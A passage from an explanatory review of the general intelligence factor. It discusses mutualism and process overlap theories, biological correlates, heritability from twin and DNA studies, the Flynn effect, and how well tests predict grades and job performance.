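Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the resources for each ability were independent but every pair of abilities helped each other develop, with a coupling of only 0.05, the abilities correlated about 0.5 and one factor fitted them well. A simulation with no coupling, in which the resources correlated 0.5, gave nearly the same result. Test scores from a single occasion therefore cannot distinguish mutual help from a common cause. When the couplings were stronger within clusters of abilities than between them, the simulation also produced group factors. Selective brain damage is less of a problem for this model than for sampling theory, because abilities that helped each other develop need not depend on each other in adulthood.

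Gilles Gignac objected that if mutualism were true, correlations should be weak in young children and strengthen with age, whereas g appears to be stable from the age of three. But in the 2006 simulations, with a coupling of 0.065 instead of 0.05, the general factor reached full strength before average ability had begun to rise much. This answers the objection but makes the model harder to refute, since it can fit either pattern.

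Training studies are another difficulty for mutualism. Jensen described people who practised repeating digits for months until some could manage 70 or more, but who could still repeat only about seven letters. In the 16-ability simulation, a lasting gain in one ability would raise each of the others by about a sixth as much. The result does not refute mutualism, because practice at digits may teach a trick rather than improve memory, but it does suggest that the helpful links are between broader abilities than repeating digits or letters.

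Following people over time is a better test. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues published a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25 who had taken vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with a higher score on either test gained more on the other. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single g. This is the most direct evidence for mutualism, though it comes from only two tests, and schooling or something else could have caused both gains.

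Van der Maas and colleagues also reported in 2017 that a network of direct links between tests fitted data from a standard adult intelligence test better than a model with g at the top. This is weaker evidence because they had used the same data to remove the non-significant links from the network.

### Process overlap theory

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a version of sampling theory that specifies the elements. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Tests of different kinds correlate because many of them require executive processes, but no single process is involved in every test. Tests of the same kind also share specific processes, which accounts for the group factors.

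According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the theory also differs from Thomson's because strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for weak executive processes. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of meeting a puzzle's spatial demands and a 50% chance of meeting its executive demands. Their chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 50%. Executive processes thus act as a bottleneck on many kinds of test.

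The theory's main weakness is that nobody has specified which executive processes matter or how they relate to one another. Conway and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the research on attention is too divided to justify choosing one list. This gap leaves the theory open to part of Loevinger's complaint about Thomson.

In *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) tested the theory on 228 young adults, who took 18 intelligence subtests and three reaction-time tasks measuring selective attention, sustained attention and the speed of simple decisions. If g comes from several overlapping processes, each measure should explain its own part of g, but all three explained the same part. Controlling for them also hardly changed the links between reasoning, memory and speed that remained after removing what those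 abilities had in common.

We would expect this result if there were a single general cause. But the study covered only two kinds of attention and measured both by reaction time, which may have made them look more alike than they are. Troche and colleagues think it is too early to reject the theory.

The rival explanations are compatible with one another, and van der Maas and colleagues have combined them in one model. In that model, abilities help each other grow, some (perhaps working memory) are more central than others, and every test draws on several abilities. A common cause could also operate. The positive manifold alone therefore gives little reason to prefer a common cause, and Jensen's case depends heavily on the biological evidence.

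### Reaction time, brain size and heritability

Jensen measured reaction times on tasks so easy that almost everyone gets them right. People with higher test scores tended to respond faster and more consistently, especially if the tests had high g loadings. Troche and colleagues found that the part of reaction time that increased as the tasks became more demanding shared about a quarter of its variation with g. Basic speed of response was unrelated to g once this part was taken into account. This finding counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which g is just the speed of the nervous system.

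The British psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh preferred to explain g as the result of overlapping processes. According to Times Higher Education's *Intelligence tests, morons and g-men*, he argued that inspection time, the length of exposure a person needs to tell two stimuli apart, is more closely related to perceptual speed than to g.

Jensen cited eight MRI studies in which brain volume and IQ correlated at about 0.40. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a lower correlation of 0.24. Jensen also asked whether the correlation holds between siblings. Height and IQ, for instance, correlate at about 0.2 in the population, but taller siblings do not score higher, so height itself is unlikely to contribute to intelligence. Two small imaging studies had found no correlation between brain volume and test scores within families, which Jensen recognised as a problem. James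 Lee and colleagues largely resolved it in 2019 with a sample of 1,022 people, in which the correlation within families was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. Brain size probably has some connection with intelligence, but a correlation of this size leaves most of g unexplained.

Jensen also pointed to the high heritability of g. This shows that genetic differences matter, but not that they act through one general property of the brain. Under mutualism, different genes could affect the resources of different abilities, and g would still be heritable.

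Van der Maas and colleagues say a perfect correlation with g would be the best evidence against mutualism, but none of these measures comes close to one. Jensen's summary of his book in Psycoloquy's *Call for Book Reviewers* (1999) still left the neurobiological basis of g "to investigate and explain".

### The method of correlated vectors

Jensen devised the method of correlated vectors to link biological measures specifically to g. The researcher lists each test's g loading in one column and its correlation with a biological measure, such as brain volume, in another, and then correlates the two columns. The columns correlated 0.65 in one study of 20 tests and 0.51 in another of 11. Jensen took such results as proof that brain volume is related to g, provided that differences in the tests' reliability could not explain them.

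A high correlation between the columns can easily mislead, because the two sets of figures can rise and fall together even if all the correlations with brain volume are tiny. It also does not distinguish a common cause from its rivals, as the three tests from the sampling example show. Suppose first that g is a single cause and correlates 0.3 with brain volume. Then suppose that there is no g, only 100 independent elements, each correlating 0.03 with brain volume.

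| Share of elements drawn | g loading | Correlation with brain volume if g is one cause | Correlation with brain volume if there are only elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | √64 × 0.03 = 0.24 |
| 49% | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | √49 × 0.03 = 0.21 |
| 36% | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | √36 × 0.03 = 0.18 |

The columns correlate perfectly either way. On the sampling theory, a test with a high g loading draws on more elements, so it correlates more strongly with anything related to them.

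Van der Maas and colleagues show that mutualism can also produce these patterns. An ability may have a high g loading because it helps many others or because many others help it, and the loading does not show which. Their model less easily reproduces Jensen's finding that tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. To reproduce it, they had to assume small genetic correlations between the resources, and they admit that correlated resources undermine the idea of mutualism.

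### Spearman's hypothesis and group differences

Jensen was already widely known for "How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?", a 1969 article in the *Harvard Educational Review*. In it he claimed that differences in IQ between individuals were largely genetic, and that programmes to raise the IQs of disadvantaged children had produced little lasting gain. Most controversially, he argued that environment alone could not adequately explain the difference in average scores between Black and White Americans, and that researchers should consider genetic causes as well. In a 1973 book he went further, proposing that genes and environment contributed to the gap in about the same proportions as they did to differences within each group.

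In the 1980s Jensen used correlated vectors to support what he called Spearman's hypothesis, a name he based on a remark by Spearman. The weaker form of the hypothesis is that the Black–White gap is larger on tests with higher g loadings. The stronger form is that the gap is mainly or entirely a difference in g. Evidence for the weaker form does not establish the stronger one. Conor Dolan compared explicit statistical models in 2000 and found that a difference in g was only one of several explanations that could account for the scores. Even a difference in g would not have to be genetic. James Flynn argued that environmental disadvantage would also produce larger gaps on more complex tasks, which tend to have higher g loadings.

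Heritability within groups cannot fill this gap, because it describes differences among people in one population under that population's conditions. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave a well-known illustration in 1970. In his example, a farmer plants handfuls of the same genetically varied seed in two plots, one with uniformly good soil and the other with uniformly poor soil. Differences in height within each plot are entirely genetic, because the plants share the same soil, but the difference in average height between the plots is entirely due to the soil.

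Average IQ scores have risen far too fast for genetic change to explain, even though IQ is highly heritable within each generation. Flynn documented these gains, which van der Maas and colleagues put at around one standard deviation per generation. There is a strong scientific consensus against the claim that genetic differences explain the gap in average IQ scores between Black and White Americans.

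## Stability, heritability and predictive validity

Researchers can measure how stable and heritable differences in ability are, and what they predict, without settling what g is. Most studies use an IQ or another total score instead of an extracted g factor, and the two correlate very highly when the test battery is varied. Some of the largest studies used one short test, so several of their figures are lower than they would be for g.

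### Rank order and average level

Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at one age and at a later age. It shows whether people keep their places relative to one another, but not whether their ability has stayed the same, since adding ten points to everyone's score would leave the correlation unchanged.

*The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,288 test-retest correlations from 205 studies of 87,408 people. At age 20, the average correlation between tests taken five years apart was 0.76. Stability was low in preschool children, rose quickly during childhood and stayed high from late adolescence into old age. General intelligence was the most stable ability, but many specific abilities were about as stable, so stability gives little reason to single out g.

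A correlation of 0.76 still leaves room for people to move. On the IQ scale, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation 15, people who score 130 at age 20 would average

100 + 0.76 × 30 = 123

five years later, and about a third of them would score below 113 or above 133. Some of that movement is measurement error. Breit and colleagues took 0.80 as the minimum for decisions about an individual, and in children they expect tests to reach it only after age 7 and over short intervals. A school that assigns five-year-olds to a gifted programme for years on the strength of one test will therefore misplace many of them.

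The longest follow-ups come from Scotland, which tested nearly all its 11-year-olds in 1932 and 1947. Ian Deary and colleagues traced some of them in old age. According to Breit and colleagues, scores correlated 0.67 over 59 years and 0.54 over 79 years. People who reach 90 and volunteer for a test are probably more alike in ability than the full group tested at 11, which would lower the 79-year correlation. Even so, scores at 11 account for only 29% of the variance in scores at 90.

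The rise in average scores that Flynn documented is known as the Flynn effect. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek analysed data from almost four million people in 31 countries and estimated the rise at about 2.8 IQ points per decade. It was larger for fluid tests (4.1 points) than for crystallized ones (2.1). Most people never notice the rise because publishers periodically reset their tests to an average of 100.

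The Flynn effect is compatible with stable scores because the two findings compare different people. The Scottish correlations follow people born in the same year, who can keep their rank within that group however well later generations do. The Flynn effect compares people of the same age born in different years. Height followed a similar pattern, with successive generations growing taller while tall children still tended to become tall adults.

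Researchers have proposed that better schooling, nutrition and health, smaller families, and more practice at abstract thinking caused the rise in scores, but they have not agreed on how much each contributed. Evidence from Norway points to environmental causes. Norwegian military conscripts' scores rose with each generation until those born in the mid-1970s, then fell. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that both trends also appeared between brothers, so changes in which families had more children cannot explain them.

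It is less clear whether g itself rose. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared generations on several test batteries and found that a rise in the common factors could not fully explain the gains, because scores on some subtests had risen more than this would produce and others less. The same score can therefore mean different things in 1950 and 2000, even if the tests ranked people well within each generation.

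### The twin method

Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 60% does not mean that 60% of a person's intelligence comes from their genes, or that intelligence cannot be changed. Heritability rises when conditions become more equal, for example if a country gives all its children equally good schools. Lewontin illustrated this with plants grown in uniform soil.

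The usual estimate compares identical twins, who share all their inherited DNA variants, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Suppose that identical twins' scores correlate 0.75 and fraternal twins' scores 0.45. The gap of 0.30 reflects the half of the genetic influence that fraternal twins don't share, so doubling it gives the whole:

genetic differences = 2 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.60

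shared environment = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15

everything else = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25

Shared environment is whatever makes twins in the same family alike apart from their genes. The last quarter of the variance comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error.

This calculation, known as Falconer's formula, assumes that genetic effects add up, that both kinds of twins share their environments to the same degree, and that parents are no more alike genetically than two people chosen at random. Modest violations of these assumptions can change the estimate substantially in either direction. If more similar treatment had raised the identical twins' correlation by 0.05, the genetic share would be 2 × (0.70 − 0.45), or 50%. Genetic similarity between parents makes the formula underestimate the genetic share. If fraternal twins shared 60% of the relevant genetic variation instead of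 half, the genetic share would be 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

Heritability estimates rise with age. Claire Haworth and colleagues pooled data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries in 2010 and found a heritability of 41% at age 9, 55% at 12 and 66% at 17. A common explanation is that children increasingly choose their own surroundings. A child with a slight genetic leaning towards reading reads more, which widens the original difference. The twin formula counts this effect as genetic, although it works through the environment.

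Some of the genetic influence on cognitive abilities is independent of g. Procopio, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-polygenic score prediction of mathematics, reading, and language abilities*, studied about 5,000 pairs of 12-year-old twins. Reading, mathematics and language were 53% heritable on average, and still 40% heritable after the researchers removed g from the scores. They also note that the genetic influences on different abilities typically correlate about 0.50. Many DNA variants must therefore affect several abilities, but a large part of the genetic influence is specific to one ability.

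### From twins to DNA

Researchers can also use DNA to predict traits without studying twins. A polygenic score does this by adding up the small estimated effects of many DNA variants. In *DNA and IQ*, Oxley, Wilding and von Stumm (2024) combined 32 estimates from nine samples and found that the leading polygenic score for intelligence correlated 0.245 with measured intelligence, which means it accounted for 6% of the differences between people. Everyone in these samples had European ancestry, and such scores usually predict less well in other populations.

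Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, improved the prediction by combining that score with one for years of schooling. In about 10,000 white British twins, the combined score predicted almost none of the differences in g between the ages of 2 and 4, but 12% of them by age 25. The early predictions were weak partly because test scores at age 2 correlated only 0.11 with scores at 25.

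Polygenic scores predict an individual's IQ only loosely. Nineteen of the twins had scores more than three standard deviations above the average, and their IQs in middle childhood averaged only about 110.

Some of this prediction comes from the family environment. Parents pass on their genes and also provide a home influenced by those genes, so a child's polygenic score partly reflects what the home is like. Comparing siblings is a good check because they grow up in the same home. In 2019, Saskia Selzam and colleagues compared fraternal twins from the same British study. For cognitive and educational traits, polygenic scores predicted differences between families about 60% more strongly than differences within them, and most of that gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the families' socioeconomic status. Lin and Plomin's 12% comes from comparing unrelated people, so it includes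 any such family effects.

Whole genomes capture far more of the variation in intelligence than a polygenic score does. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the complete DNA sequences of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They tested whether unrelated people who share slightly more DNA also have slightly more similar traits, rather than adding up estimated effects as a polygenic score does. They estimated the heritability of fluid intelligence at 33%, compared with 40% from relatives in the same study, and chance could explain the difference (P = 0.084).

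| Evidence | Measure | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Polygenic score (Oxley and colleagues) | Various intelligence tests | 6% |
| Combined polygenic score (Lin and Plomin) | g at age 25 | 12% |
| Whole genomes (Wainschtein and colleagues) | Short test of fluid intelligence | 33% |
| Relatives (Wainschtein and colleagues) | The same test | 40% |
| Twins (Haworth and colleagues) | g at age 17 | 66% |

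The gap between the polygenic scores and the whole-genome figure is mainly due to sample size. Each variant has a tiny effect, and even the 270,000 people used to build the leading intelligence score are too few to estimate thousands of such effects accurately.

Researchers disagree about why the DNA estimate of 33% is lower than the twin estimates. One view is that the twin estimates are about right and the DNA estimate is low for technical reasons. The fluid intelligence test in UK Biobank lasts two minutes, and people's scores correlate only about 0.65 when they take it again some years later. Dividing 33% by 0.65 gives an estimate of about 50% for an error-free test. Very rare variants, which the analysis left out, could add a little more.

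On the other reading, the twin estimates are too high, because identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins or because genes interact in ways the formula ignores. The DNA figure could be too high as well. Wainschtein and colleagues found that local geography within Britain had significantly inflated their first estimates for fluid intelligence and education, and they corrected for it. Comparing unrelated people also doesn't remove the influence of parents' genes on the home.

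The 2026 result makes it hard to argue that the heritability of intelligence is mostly an artifact of twin studies. It doesn't establish the twin-study estimate of 60% or more. Large studies of siblings' DNA would better show how much of the 33% is due to the children's own genes.

### Grades

Predictive validity is the correlation between a test score and a later outcome. A high correlation makes a test useful for forecasting, but it does not show that the ability being tested caused the outcome, or that g is more than an index of many separate abilities.

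School grades have some of the highest correlations with intelligence test scores. In 2015, Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples totalling 105,185 pupils and found a corrected correlation of 0.54, so the two share about 29% of their variation. Intelligence influences grades, but education also influences intelligence. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob reviewed studies of more than 600,000 people and concluded that each extra year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points.

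The correlation is lower among students who finish college. Cucina, Byle and Burtnick (2025), in *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades*, used records of 35,446 American graduates who had taken 59 tests in high school in 1960. A g score that left out the general-knowledge tests correlated 0.32 with their college grades, and conscientiousness correlated 0.17. Graduates are a selected group, so these uncorrected figures understate how well the tests would predict grades if everyone went to college.

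### Job performance

For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Studies in ordinary workplaces typically find a correlation of about 0.25, and two statistical corrections account for the difference.

The first allows for unreliable ratings. Most studies measure performance by asking a supervisor, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. If their ratings correlate 0.52, Spearman's correction for attenuation, which researchers apply here only to the ratings, gives

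0.25 / √0.52 = 0.35

The second correction deals with range restriction, the problem Spearman saw in Wissler's study of students. An employer who hires only high scorers ends up with workers who differ less than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Hunter estimated that the spread of workers' scores was 0.67 times the spread in the unrestricted group. The correction uses the inverse of that ratio, U = 1/0.67 = 1.49:

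corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²) = 1.49 × 0.35 / √(1 + 1.23 × 0.12) = 0.48

The two corrections have almost doubled the correlation, and the second accounts for more than half of the increase.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain why they rejected the second step, the correction for range restriction. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants and later rates those it hired, so researchers can see how much hiring narrowed the range of scores. In a concurrent study, the employer tests current employees, most of whom were hired on other grounds, so the narrowing should be slight. About 80% of studies are concurrent, but earlier reviewers had applied the large correction from predictive studies to every study. Sackett and colleagues made no range correction without a sound basis, and their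 2022 estimate of the validity of general ability was 0.31.

The correlation is even lower in newer studies. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after correcting for unreliable ratings and, in predictive studies only, for range restriction.

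If test scores correlate 0.51 with job performance, about 67 in 100 people who score in the top half on the test will also be in the top half for job performance. The figure falls to about 60 with a correlation of 0.31 and 57 with a correlation of 0.22. With no correlation, it would be 50.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and colleagues assumed the narrowing was slight without checking. Employers often re-examine tests they already use for hiring, and dismissals and promotions also narrow the range. Their reply is strong because most of the old data came from one US Employment Service battery whose manual records the spread of scores in every sample, and Hunter calculated the 0.67 from those figures.

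But Hunter compared workers in each job with the whole working population, which varies more than the applicants for a particular job. Ones and Viswesvaran cite evidence that the difference in spread is only about 10%, which would lower the 0.48 in the example to 0.45. That may have been true of the older data. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike as education has spread. Range corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases.

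Steel and Fariborzi think employers increasingly use degrees as a stand-in for ability. If so, ability could still matter at work even though test scores correlate only weakly with job performance among today's applicants, because many people who would have struggled never apply. An employer choosing among applicants should still expect a correlation nearer 0.22 than 0.51.

Critics also argue that a single average hides differences between jobs. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* faults Sackett and colleagues for ignoring job complexity. In the Employment Service data, Ones and Viswesvaran report correlations of 0.13 for unskilled jobs and 0.32 for professional and managerial jobs, before correction for unreliable ratings or range restriction.

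How well general ability predicts job performance depends strongly on how performance is measured. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports that in a large US Army project, after correction for range restriction, general ability correlated 0.65 with soldiers' proficiency at their tasks but only 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers. Both results can be right because ratings also reflect effort and cooperation.

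Six of the critics later co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions. The choice of estimate matters a great deal to employers who combine several selection methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated that dropping the ability test from a set of six predictors would cut the set's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones.

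### Specific abilities and family background

Specific abilities usually add little to predictions that already include g. Cucina and colleagues found that, of all their tests, only a grammar test modestly improved predictions of college grades beyond what g predicted, while a test of mathematical knowledge added nothing.

Murphy (2017) accepts in *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* that g is hard to beat for general forecasting, but considers the consensus against specific abilities premature. Most studies tried to predict overall job performance, a broad outcome that favours a broad predictor such as g. Nye, Ma and Wee add in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* that researchers have mostly tested the narrow abilities that correlate most highly with g, and these can improve least on its predictions. A specific ability is more likely to improve prediction when it is fairly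 distinct from g and closely matched to the task, as spatial ability might be for reading technical drawings.

Family background could produce some of these correlations, since prosperous parents may raise both a child's test scores and later grades or income. Measured social position does not seem to explain much of the link with college grades. Sackett and colleagues reported in 2009 that the correlation between American admissions tests and college grades fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 after they controlled for parents' education, occupation and income.

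Such measures leave out much of what differs between homes, so siblings again provide a stricter comparison. Charles Murray found in 1998 that American siblings with higher test scores generally went on to earn more than the brothers and sisters they grew up with, so differences between families cannot fully explain the link between scores and earnings. But siblings also differ in health, motivation and about half of the DNA variants that vary between people, any of which could affect both. Studies of job performance usually compare unrelated workers, so it is unclear how much of even the 0.22 comes from their upbringing.
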